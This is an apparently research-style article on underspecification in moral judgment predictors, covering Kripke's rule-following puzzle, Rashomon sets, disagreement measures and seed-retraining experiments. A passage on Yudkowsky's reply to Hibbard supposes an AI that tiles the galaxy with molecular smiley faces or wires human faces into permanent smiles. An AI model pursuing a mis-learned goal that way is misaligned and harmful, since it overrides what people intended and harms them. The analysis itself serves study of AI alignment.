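# Underspecification in machine-learned moral judgment predictors

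## Moral judgment predictors and the many rules that fit their data

A moral judgment predictor is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an act or situation and outputs the moral verdict people would give. Researchers train the model on cases that people have already judged, then test it on other cases from the same source. Suppose a team builds two such models, and they agree on several thousand everyday test cases. Both output "wrong" for theft, cruelty to animals and murder, and "not wrong" for harmless acts. The team then enters a case unlike any in the training data, in which a dying man in constant pain begs a friend to end his life and the friend gives him a lethal injection. One model outputs "wrong" and the other outputs "not wrong".

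The split may have arisen because one model learned that killing a person is wrong, while the other learned that killing a person who wants to live is wrong. If every victim in the training and test data wanted to live, the two rules gave the same verdict in every case, so neither training nor testing could distinguish them.

Perhaps the good test score established only that accuracy did not reveal which rule a model had learned, which could be true even if every training run on those data ended in the same rule. A stronger claim is that training did not determine which rule the model learned, so a second run could have produced the other model. This property of a training procedure is called underspecification. A still stronger, philosophical claim is that there is no fact about which concept of wrongness the model has. The three claims require different evidence. A procedure might be badly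 underspecified and still produce models that each have a definite concept.

### How a predictor is made

Most predictors begin as general language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters using a very large body of text, without human labels, so that the network gets better at filling in missing words or continuing a passage. Researchers then fine-tune the model on cases labelled with human verdicts. For each case, the model outputs a probability p that the act is wrong, and a loss function measures the mismatch between p and the label, typically as −log p if the label is "wrong" and −log(1 − p) if it is "not wrong". The procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of cases a few times.

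In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used this method with four pretrained models and their own dataset, ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples. After training, one of the models, BERT-base, rated "I kicked my dog" as wrong with 99.7% confidence.

No step in this procedure specifies a rule. The loss depends only on the model's outputs for the labelled cases, so two parameter settings that give the same outputs on those cases have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other cases.

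A model could also reach a low loss by memorising its training cases. To rule this out, researchers keep some labelled cases out of training and measure the share that the finished model gets right, called its held-out accuracy. *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates the strength and weakness of this check with a story that Yudkowsky warns may not be true. Army researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of the photographs, and it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests it on different photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The held-out photographs ruled out memorisation,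 but they couldn't show whether the network was detecting tanks or cloudy weather, because the tanks in them had also been photographed on cloudy days.

The Pentagon's photographs were out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases of a kind that the source of the training data rarely or never produces. Addition is a clearer example because the correct rule is known. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports models that add almost perfectly when the numbers are no longer than those in training, but whose accuracy collapses on longer numbers, even though the rule for adding is the same.

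Training also depends on chance, because the software draws its random choices from a generator that starts from a single number, the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names two main ways the seed affects a fine-tuned model, which are by setting the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. Two runs that differ only in the seed therefore produce different models, which can get the same score while giving different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, illustrate this with two models that each score 60% but give the same answer on only 20% of the cases. This would happen if, out of 100 yes/no questions, both models got the same 20 right and each got another 40 right that the other got wrong. More accurate models can disagree less on the test, and two that score 90% can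 differ on at most 20 questions in 100. Even two models with perfect scores, which must agree on every test case, could still differ on every case of a kind that the test omits.

### Where the ETHICS labels came from

What a test omits depends on how its makers collect and clean its data. ETHICS is a good example because Hendrycks and colleagues documented this process closely and because others still rely on the benchmark, which *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, describes as widely used. Four of its five parts draw on ideas of justice, duty, virtue and well-being. The fifth, commonsense morality, is closest to the imagined predictors above. Each item in this part is a first-person story, and the model must predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what the story describes. The training set has 13,910 stories and the ordinary test set has 3,885.

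About half of the commonsense stories are one or two sentences long. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote these after passing a qualification test. The team asked them for one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong, with only small differences in wording between neighbouring scenarios. Five other workers then relabelled each story, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed.

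The longer stories are one to six paragraphs long and come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team counted the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear verdict and kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. It removed highly sexual or political posts and balanced the number of "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts. It put about a thousand long posts on which readers were divided into a separate set, to test whether models can detect disagreement.

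The team also built a second test set, called Hard Test, to catch models that rely on superficial cues. It repeatedly trained two small models on four fifths of the candidate examples, measured their loss on the remaining fifth, and reserved the examples with the highest average loss for Hard Test. These examples are harder, but they come from the same workers and the same forum as the others, so a high score still reflects performance on familiar kinds of case. The ordinary test set was not fully held out, because the team used it to choose training settings such as the number of passes through the data.

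Two design decisions are directly relevant to the lethal injection. The team avoided asking workers about divisive topics, giving mercy killing and capital punishment as examples. It also labelled acts by whether they are usually wrong, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though the paper acknowledges that a firefighter might break in to save someone from a fire. A model that learned "breaking in is wrong" and one that learned "breaking in is wrong except to save a life" therefore score the same on that example.

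These were sensible decisions for a test that needs an answer key. If readers split evenly on a story, no label for it is correct, and a model's score on it would mean little. But people who hold different moral rules tend to agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones, so a story that passes the agreement filter is likely to be one on which their rules coincide. The filter thus removes much of the evidence that could distinguish those rules. The close pairs of scenarios, by contrast, eliminate crude rules that depend on topic alone, such as labeling every story with a wallet in it as wrong, because a small edit can reverse a story's label without changing its topic.

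*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of datasets in this field, lists among the field's problems its "critical reliance on laypeople" to put complex theoretical concepts into practice. Laypeople are the right judges for a predictor of what people would say, but their labels become a problem when someone treats them as evidence about justice or duty as philosophers define them.

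### Plus, quus and wrong

Philosophers had the underlying puzzle long before anyone trained a network on moral stories. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now works out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, "quus":

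x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. In a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke concedes that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function, and any finite number of examples fits infinitely many functions. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Nelson Goodman had made a related point with the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the word applies to things examined before some future time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined so far therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

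The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker perfect memory and full access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, and still asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. The challenge therefore concerns more than a gap in someone's knowledge. Similarly, anyone can enter the lethal injection case into a computer model, read the verdict and, in principle, inspect every parameter, but they would still face Kripke's question of what makes that verdict a correct or mistaken use of the model's concept.

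We can easily construct the moral version by defining an act as "quong" if and only if it is wrong and of a kind that the training source produces. A model that had learned "quong" would match a model that had learned "wrong" on every training case and every held-out case, but would classify any atrocity of a new kind as not wrong. Few people would expect a network to learn this. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild", and "quong" has the same arbitrary break. The two rules about killing have no such break, and both are short and have serious human defenders. Rival rules in ethics need not be wild, which makes the puzzle more practical there than in arithmetic.

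Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. Training data take the place of the speaker's past sums, and they conclude that held-out accuracy is not sufficient evidence that a model has acquired a rule. One of their experiments gives this some support. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, an explicit step-by-step rule for addition and asked it to write out each step before the total. On 100 problems with five-digit numbers, it got 90 totals right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of steps. A correct total was therefore poor evidence that the model had applied the rule in the prompt. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because the correct way to extend the rule is known in advance. The lethal injection case has no such answer, so an observer who sees two predictors disagree about it cannot look up which one is wrong.

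Kripke's sceptic would argue that designers can't avoid this problem by writing the moral rule down, because an instruction also consists of words, and a deviant reading can fit them just as well as the intended one. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies the Interpretation Problem to machine ethics, where a machine may find a valid reading of its rules that its designers reject. For example, the rule "Do not harm people" leaves the verdict on the lethal injection about as open as the labelled cases did.

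### A classifier trained on smiles

An early form of this worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, arose over a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. He suggested that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human expressions, voices and body language, then make what they learned the fixed basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent system would recognise expressions better than any human and could not possibly be fooled by a picture of a smile.

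In his reply, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants that telling a molecular smiley from a human face is trivial, because the two images differ. The difficulty is deciding whether the smiley should count as a positive example, which nothing in the images settles. In the essay's example, the training data contain three smiles labelled positive and eight other items (frowns, cats, a boat, a car) labelled negative. The system later receives eleven new items, including a fourth smile and two molecular smileys. A rule that counts only the human smile as positive and a rule that also counts the smileys both fit the training data perfectly.

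Yudkowsky supports this by counting the possible rules for classifying images. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. A smaller, moral example shows how labels reduce the possibilities. If only three yes/no features of an act mattered, there would be eight kinds of act and 2^8 = 256 possible rules for sorting them into wrong and not wrong. Labels for six of the eight kinds would leave four rules, one for each combination of verdicts on the two unlabelled kinds. A learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others when all of them fit the data, determines which of the four it settles on.

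The essay also gives a moral example close to the case of the dying man. Terri Schiavo was an American patient with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. Yudkowsky argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a system whether switching off that support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make the case hard did not affect how anyone labeled a picture "living" or "dead", and a system cannot infer them from the labels.

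Yudkowsky also argues that even a system with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile might wire human faces into permanent smiles once it had the power to. In that case, the failure would come from the designers choosing a bad goal rather than from the system learning the wrong category.

The Schiavo argument needs some adjustment for pretrained models. Their labelled cases may omit life support and mercy killing, but their pretraining text very likely contains much argument about both. That text can shape a model's inductive bias in fine-tuning, and it might push most models toward the same verdict on the lethal injection. The counting argument cannot rule this out, because a learner with a strong enough bias could arrive at the same rule every time, however many rules fit the labels.

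## How accuracy can leave a model's rule open

The usual definition of underspecification applies to the whole process of producing a model, because whether training settles on one rule depends on all of it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a pipeline as the full procedure that people follow to train and validate a predictor. For a moral judgment predictor, the pipeline includes the network's design, the pretraining text, the labelled cases, the fine-tuning settings and the held-out test. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance.

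The definition can be put in symbols. Let F be the function class, meaning every function from descriptions to verdicts that the network could compute under some setting of its parameters. Let P be the distribution that supplies both the training cases and the held-out cases. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss on that distribution:

R_P(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P

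Here x is the description, y is the label and ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a mistaken verdict and 0 for a correct one, the risk is simply the error rate, and held-out accuracy estimates 1 − R_P(f). The near-optimal predictors form a subset of F:

F* = all f in F whose risk R_P(f) is close to the lowest attainable

Held-out testing gives no reason to prefer one member of F* to another. The pipeline is underspecified if its runs could produce many different members.

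The definition counts only rules that training "could end in". A network might be able to compute the "quong" rule, which would then belong to F*, but that doesn't make the pipeline underspecified if no training run ever arrives at the rule. Showing that a pipeline is underspecified therefore requires training several models, or an argument about where training can lead. The definition also includes differences that don't matter in practice, as when two members of F* differ only on strings of gibberish.

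### When the data reward the wrong feature

A model can fail on new cases even if its pipeline is not underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training domain and the domain where the model is used.

Suppose a team wants a predictor to judge acts, but trains it on posts from a forum whose readers tend to forgive anyone who sounds sorry. One post in ten describes a cruel act in a remorseful tone, and readers vote "not wrong" on 80% of these. A predictor that ignores tone disagrees with the forum's labels on 8% of all posts, while one that excuses remorseful posters disagrees on only 2%. If the two do equally well on the remaining posts, the second matches the labels better by six percentage points. Nearly every training run will therefore learn to excuse remorse, and retraining with a new random seed will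 reproduce the fault.

When a team compares retrained models, structural failure shows up as shared mistakes and underspecification as disagreement between the models. Agreement among retrained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the intended rule. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) likewise note that in automated decisions generally, several models may agree on a prediction and all be wrong.

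The remedies differ too. The team with the remorseful posters needs different labels, and has to accept that a better predictor will score worse on the old test. If the pipeline is merely underspecified, a satisfactory predictor may already be in F*, and the team can use a further test to pick it out, losing little or no held-out accuracy.

The story of the tanks and the clouds fits neither description neatly. Tanks and weather predicted the photographs' labels equally well, so learning the weather instead of the tanks gave a network no advantage in accuracy. If every retrained network had still learned the weather, the cause would have been the networks' inductive bias.

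### Rashomon sets and how to measure disagreement

Research on different models that perform about equally well goes back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 named the phenomenon after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes one of Breiman's experiments, in which retraining a neural network 100 times from different random starting points produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

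A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within a small margin of the error of the best model or of a reference model, such as one already in use. Researchers define the margin, ε, in different ways. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) adds ε to the reference model's training error, while *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) multiplies that error by 1 + ε. If the reference model errs on 7.2% of cases and ε is 0.01, the first definition admits models that err on up to 8.2%, and the second admits only those that err on up to about 7.3%. These differences make figures from different papers hard to compare, and Gomez and colleagues note that there is no standard way to choose ε.

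A Rashomon set can include models that no training run would reach. Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which are simple enough to search exhaustively, so their results show which near-equal models exist. Nobody can search all the parameter settings of a language model. Gomez and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model repeatedly with different seeds and discarded the runs whose error was too high. This gives only a sample of the Rashomon set, but the pipeline returned every model in that sample, so it is more direct evidence of underspecification.

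The simplest measure compares two models, f and g, on n cases:

disagreement rate = (number of cases where f and g give different verdicts) / n

With more than two models, researchers average disagreement over all pairs. If k out of M models output "wrong" for a case and the rest output "not wrong", the share of pairs that disagree is 2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1)). With ten models, this share is 20% when one model differs from the rest and 56% when they split evenly, the maximum for ten models.

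Two other measures count the disputed cases. Marx and colleagues define ambiguity relative to a reference model, while Gomez and colleagues define arbitrariness without one:

ambiguity = (number of cases where at least one model in the set contradicts the reference model) / n

arbitrariness = (number of cases where at least two models in the set contradict each other) / n

When there are only two possible verdicts and the reference model belongs to the set, the two measures are equal, because if two models contradict each other, one of them must contradict the reference. The measures can differ when the reference is outside the set. For example, if a company's current model is the reference and outputs "wrong" for the lethal injection, while every retrained model outputs "not wrong", the case is ambiguous but not arbitrary.

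An example from Marx and colleagues shows why the choice of measure matters. It has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers, each of which gets a different group entirely wrong. All four are 75% accurate, which is the best any linear classifier can do on these cases. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the disagreement rate is 50%, but every case gets conflicting verdicts from some pair, so the ambiguity is 100%.

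Adding models to the set can never lower ambiguity, so a low figure may mean only that the search missed some models. Using a dataset for predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers whose error was within one percentage point of the best and found an ambiguity of 44%. One of those classifiers contradicted the best one on 17% of people. When they used a method that needed less computation, comparing 1,100 models from a standard statistical package, the two figures were 10% and 7%. They concluded that such methods can detect conflicting models but cannot rule them out. The number of models may matter less than their variety. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of about two million, as long as they reflected all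 the important sources of variation, including differences in the data. A few retrainings that vary only the seed may not meet that condition.

All three measures also treat a verdict as a yes or a no, which can exaggerate the conflict. Hsu and Calmon point out that if one model gives a class a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, the predicted classes differ although the models are almost identical. Their alternative measure, Rashomon Capacity, compares the probabilities instead. With two verdicts, it ranges from 1, when all models output the same probabilities, to 2, when one model gives "wrong" a probability of 1 and another gives it 0. If two predictors give the lethal injection a 51% and a 49% chance of being wrong, they may well have learned the same rule, under which the case is borderline. Probabilities of 97% and 3% would be much better evidence of different rules.

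### How much two accurate models can disagree

Accuracy does limit disagreement on the cases used to measure it. Let e1 and e2 be the error rates of two models on the same test, and let b be the share of cases that both get wrong. With two possible verdicts, the models agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. They disagree exactly where one errs and the other does not:

disagreement rate = (e1 − b) + (e2 − b) = e1 + e2 − 2b

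The overlap b cannot exceed the smaller error rate, and when it reaches that value the disagreement rate falls to the difference between e1 and e2. The overlap also cannot be less than zero, and at zero the disagreement rate is the sum of e1 and e2. Since no rate can exceed 1, the limits are:

|e1 − e2| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ min(e1 + e2, 1)

Marx and colleagues prove the upper limit geometrically. They treat the labels and the two models' verdicts as three points, with the distance between any two reflecting the number of cases on which they differ. One side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together, so the distance between the models is at most the sum of their distances from the labels. The limits also hold when there are more than two possible verdicts, because two models that are both right about a case can't disagree on it.

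Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they report that its predictions matched the labels on 92.8% of held-out examples, an error rate of 7.2%. A second model with the same accuracy could disagree with Delphi on anywhere from none to 14.4% of those examples. In a test of 1,000 cases, each model would make 72 mistakes, and if they shared none, they would disagree on 144 cases.

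The upper limit is not a forecast. In the rearrest data, the best classifier had an error rate of 32.7%, so a rival within one percentage point of it could in theory have disagreed on 66.4% of cases, but the exhaustive search found at most 17%. Chance gives another point of comparison. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate how often two decision makers with accuracies p1 and p2 would be right together or wrong together if their errors were independent:

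expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

If two models are each 92.8% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 86.6% of cases and disagree on 13.4%. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks of many designs made the same mistakes far more often than independence would predict. If moral judgment predictors also tend to share mistakes, two models with this accuracy will disagree on fewer than 13.4% of held-out cases.

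The upper limit on how many cases the models can disagree about rises quickly as models are added. Fourteen models that each make 72 mistakes in 1,000 cases make 1,008 mistakes in total, so in principle they could disagree about every case.

Accuracy also guarantees less agreement on rare kinds of case. Two models that are each 92.8% accurate can disagree on at most 14.4% of a test. If mercy killings make up 1% of the test, the models could disagree about every one of them and stay well within that limit. Their accuracy guarantees some agreement only on kinds of case that make up more than 14.4% of the test.

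Held-out accuracy does not limit how much models can differ on kinds of case that never appear in the test, even if their scores are perfect. To learn about such cases, researchers have to choose models by one measure and compare them by another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, defines two models as showing multiplicity if they perform alike on the measures used to select them but differ on another measure, such as their behaviour on out-of-distribution cases.

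### An example with harm and consent

An invented example shows how the limits work. A team collects 10,000 descriptions of acts that affect another person, trains on 8,000 and holds out 2,000 with the same mix of cases. Readers vote on each act, and the majority verdict becomes the label. One possible rule is that an act is wrong if it harms someone. Another is that an act is wrong if the person affected has not consented to it. In most everyday acts, harm and lack of consent go together, so the held-out set looks like this:

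| Kind of act | Cases | Labels of "wrong" | Harm rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without consent, such as stealing a bicycle | 980 | 980 | wrong | wrong |
| No harm, with consent, such as cooking for a guest | 1,000 | 0 | not wrong | not wrong |
| Harm with consent, such as breaking an opponent's nose in a boxing match | 12 | 4 | wrong | not wrong |
| No harm, without consent, such as secretly reading a flatmate's diary | 8 | 6 | not wrong | wrong |

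Both rules are right about all 1,980 cases in the first two rows. The other 20 cases are mixed, meaning that each involves harm or lack of consent but not both. The consent rule matches 14 of their labels and the harm rule matches the other 6, so the consent rule scores 99.7% overall and the harm rule 99.3%. Those scores would give a team little reason to choose one rule over the other, since 20 coin tosses come out at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. The two rules disagree on 1% of the held-out cases, which is the most their error rates allow because it equals the sum of those rates.

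Now the team applies both rules to 1,000 cases from a hospital ethics committee. Of these, 100 involve both harm and lack of consent, and another 100 involve neither. In 500 cases a patient has agreed to something harmful, and in 300 a doctor has done something harmless without asking. The rules give opposite verdicts on these last 800 cases. Neither rule has changed, but their disagreement rate has risen from 1% to 80% because many more of the new cases involve only harm or only lack of consent.

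Genetics provides a real example of features that are this hard to separate. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a model can often predict a trait about equally well from either of two neighbours. This stops being true in a population where the two variants occur together less often. Medical genomics is one of the fields D'Amour and colleagues draw their examples from.

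The counts show only that both rules have nearly the same risk. The pipeline is underspecified if different runs would learn different rules. The training set contains 80 mixed cases, and if their labels divide in the same proportion, the consent rule fits 56 and the harm rule 24. That difference would push training slightly toward the consent rule, and a network's inductive bias could easily outweigh or reinforce this effect.

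### What an agreement filter removes

Only the 20 mixed cases in the test set and the 80 in the training set distinguish the two rules. Readers are also most likely to disagree on these cases, since some people care more about harm and others about consent. Suppose that no mixed case drew a majority larger than 80%, and that the team keeps only cases with at least 95% agreement, as ETHICS did for its long forum posts. This filter removes all 100 mixed cases. Both rules now score 100% on the remaining 1,980 test cases and fit the remaining 7,920 training cases equally well. The filter has raised the accuracy of both rules while removing the slight evidence favoring the consent rule.

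A filter that relies on a few raters lets more disputed cases through. For the short ETHICS stories, at least four out of five workers had to agree. If 70% of people would give one verdict on a story and 30% the other, a panel of five meets that threshold about 56% of the time. Even when people are evenly divided, a panel meets it 37.5% of the time, and the label is then random.

Research on other language tasks gives the argument some indirect support. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) classes a training example as ambiguous if a model's confidence in the correct answer varies a lot between passes through the data. Training on such examples improved results on out-of-distribution tests and had little or no effect on ordinary ones. *WANLI* (2022), which describes a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, suggests that ambiguous examples may help because they include rare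 counterexamples to misleading patterns in the rest of the data. Boxing matches and secretly read diaries would be such counterexamples in the harm and consent data. But *Dataset Cartography* measures ambiguity by a model's confidence, and people may have agreed about many of the ambiguous examples, so its results do not show that training on cases people dispute would also help.

The argument also assumes that people disagree because they hold different moral rules. They may instead have misread the story or filled in missing details differently, in which case the filter mostly removes noise. Hendrycks and colleagues asked ten workers in India to relabel each short story in the commonsense test set, and the majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that many mismatches came from misunderstandings, including misread idioms, and that cultural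 differences explained a small fraction at most.

A second assumption, that no case on which people agree could distinguish the rules, is often false. Almost everyone would accept that a dentist may pull a patient's tooth with permission. If pulling a tooth counts as harm, a few dozen such cases would pass any agreement filter and be strong evidence against the simple harm rule. Filtering for agreement mainly hides how the rules differ on questions that divide people, such as whether consent can justify a killing.

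The disputed cases must also have been collected. The ETHICS team avoided asking workers about divisive topics, so much of the relevant evidence may have been missing before any filter was applied. Keeping disputed cases helps only if their labels favour one rule. If readers are evenly split, a single label of "wrong" or "not wrong" would add noise, although a team could instead train the model to predict the share of readers who chose each verdict.

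Gomez and colleagues found that retrained models for detecting toxic text often disagreed with one another even on examples where all the human annotators agreed.

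## Experiments that retrain the same model with different random seeds

Gomez and colleagues produced those conflicting verdicts by training one model repeatedly on the same labels and changing only the random seed. This design isolates underspecification best because the runs share their training data, architecture and settings, so their verdicts can differ only by chance. When models from two companies give different verdicts on a case, any of those three factors could be the cause.

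Retraining with different seeds captures only part of the underspecification. Developers also choose a pretrained model, the number of passes through the data and much else, often with little reason to prefer one option, and any of these choices could change verdicts too. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use models that are now small and old, partly because training a large model dozens of times is expensive.

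### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns grammar, where nobody disputes the right answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model classifies each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained parameters and made three passes through the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

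On 9,815 held-out pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of pairs on average. Two models with error rates of about 16% could disagree on up to 32% of pairs, but these disagreed on an average of only 6.9%, so they shared most of their mistakes. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526. On the other 28%, some were right and others wrong.

The researchers then gave the models a stress test, which is designed to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. The test, HANS, targets shortcuts that models tend to learn from MNLI, such as judging that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither implies the other. On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from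 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. The right answer is always that the first sentence does not imply the second, so the worst model, which got every swap wrong, gave the opposite answer to the best model on 66.2% of them. On the ordinary test, their scores were at most 1.2 points apart.

Comparing seeds could not have exposed the faults that all the runs shared. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no model got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. Even the best model on the swaps did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The 100 runs therefore relied on the shortcut to different degrees, rather than dividing into some that had learned grammar and others that had learned the shortcut. Retrained moral judgment predictors might likewise fall somewhere between two simple rules about killing.

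McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which the runs divided more cleanly. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others had a strong bias toward one rule in some runs and toward the other rule in other runs. The data resemble the invented example of harm and consent after the agreement filter has removed every mixed case, which suggests that the outcome in that example would depend on the network as well as the labels.

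All 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained model, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating pretraining as well would make the runs differ more. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times. Their stress tests measured how much the models relied on gender stereotypes about occupations, for example when working out whether "she" refers to a nurse or someone else. Models with similar test accuracy varied widely in how much they relied on stereotypes, and the more accurate models did not rely on them noticeably more or less than the others. On the pronoun task, models that came from the same pretraining run resembled one another, so randomness in pretraining influenced which shortcut the fine-tuned model used.

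### Verdicts on toxic text

Detecting toxic comments is closer to moral judgment, because human labels are the only standard of correctness. Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned a toxicity model 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit abuse, and kept the 35 runs whose error was close to that of a popular public model. They tested these on ToxiGen and three other datasets. The 35 models were not unanimous on 34.2% of the texts, but an average pair disagreed on only 8.3%. They repeated the experiment with a second model and dataset, keeping 16 of 20 runs, and the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. Based on these results, they state that about 30% of verdicts can change with the seed.

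On a typical disputed text, about 30 of the 35 models gave one verdict and about 5 gave the other, so a company that picked one of the models at random would get the minority verdict about one time in seven. The paper compares verdicts on such texts to a judge flipping a coin, but its figures suggest the odds are far from even.

The retrained models disagreed only slightly more on unfamiliar data. The average pair disagreed on 6.8% of texts from ToxiGen itself and on 8.4% to 8.7% of texts from the other three datasets. Accuracy changed much more. The public model was right on 83.4% of ToxiGen but only 58.1% of DynaHate, a dataset designed to fool classifiers. If the retrained models did about as badly on DynaHate, a typical pair shared roughly nine tenths of its mistakes. The swapped sentences had divided the BERT models far more because those models relied on the shortcut to different degrees.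 Models that have learned different rules can still give the same answers on many unfamiliar cases.

Two of the paper's comparisons are relevant to moral data. The retrained models disagreed more often about texts that had divided the human annotators, even though nothing in training marked those texts as disputed. They also disagreed about texts on which the annotators were unanimous, so human disagreement cannot explain all the disagreement among models. In the second set of models, conflicting verdicts were more than twice as common for racist texts as for misogynist or misandrist texts. An average over a whole moral test could similarly hide strong disagreement on one topic.

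A more reassuring result comes from Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, who built 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would return. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them. The conflicts mostly concerned people whose scores were close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models need not lead to severe conflict, while Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary verdicts "rampant". Their numbers are nearly the same:

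| Experiment | Models | Cases on which an average pair disagrees | Cases with any conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, ordinary test | 100 | 6.9% | at least 28% |
| Gomez and colleagues, first model | 35 | 8.3% | 34.2% |
| Gomez and colleagues, second model | 16 | 6.9% | 23.9% |
| Singh and Castillo | 78 | 9% | about 30% |

The prison models are weaker evidence about seeds than the models in the other three rows. They came from an optimisation program that searched for accurate scoring rules with similar error rates across demographic groups, and it allowed only rules in which a worse risk factor never lowers the score. These restrictions may have made the models agree more. Their weights on particular facts about a person still varied a great deal, so models can apparently use quite different rules and agree about most of the people they were built to assess.

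### Reward models and shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much chance at each stage of training affects reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's outputs. They pretrained a language model called T5 five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. Accuracy on held-out preferences barely varied. For the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful answers (0.6 points). Pretraining stopped before one full pass through the text collection, and the pretraining seed determined which part the model saw, so changing the seed also slightly changed the data.

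In one test, a language model wrote 16 answers to a prompt and each reward model picked the best. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. This rate overstates the conflict between them, because random picks would differ 94% of the time and two good models can differ simply because the top answers are almost equally good. The scores are better evidence of real conflict. Each reward model scored its own pick more highly than the others did, and models from other pretrainings scored it lowest. This gap did not disappear in the larger models.

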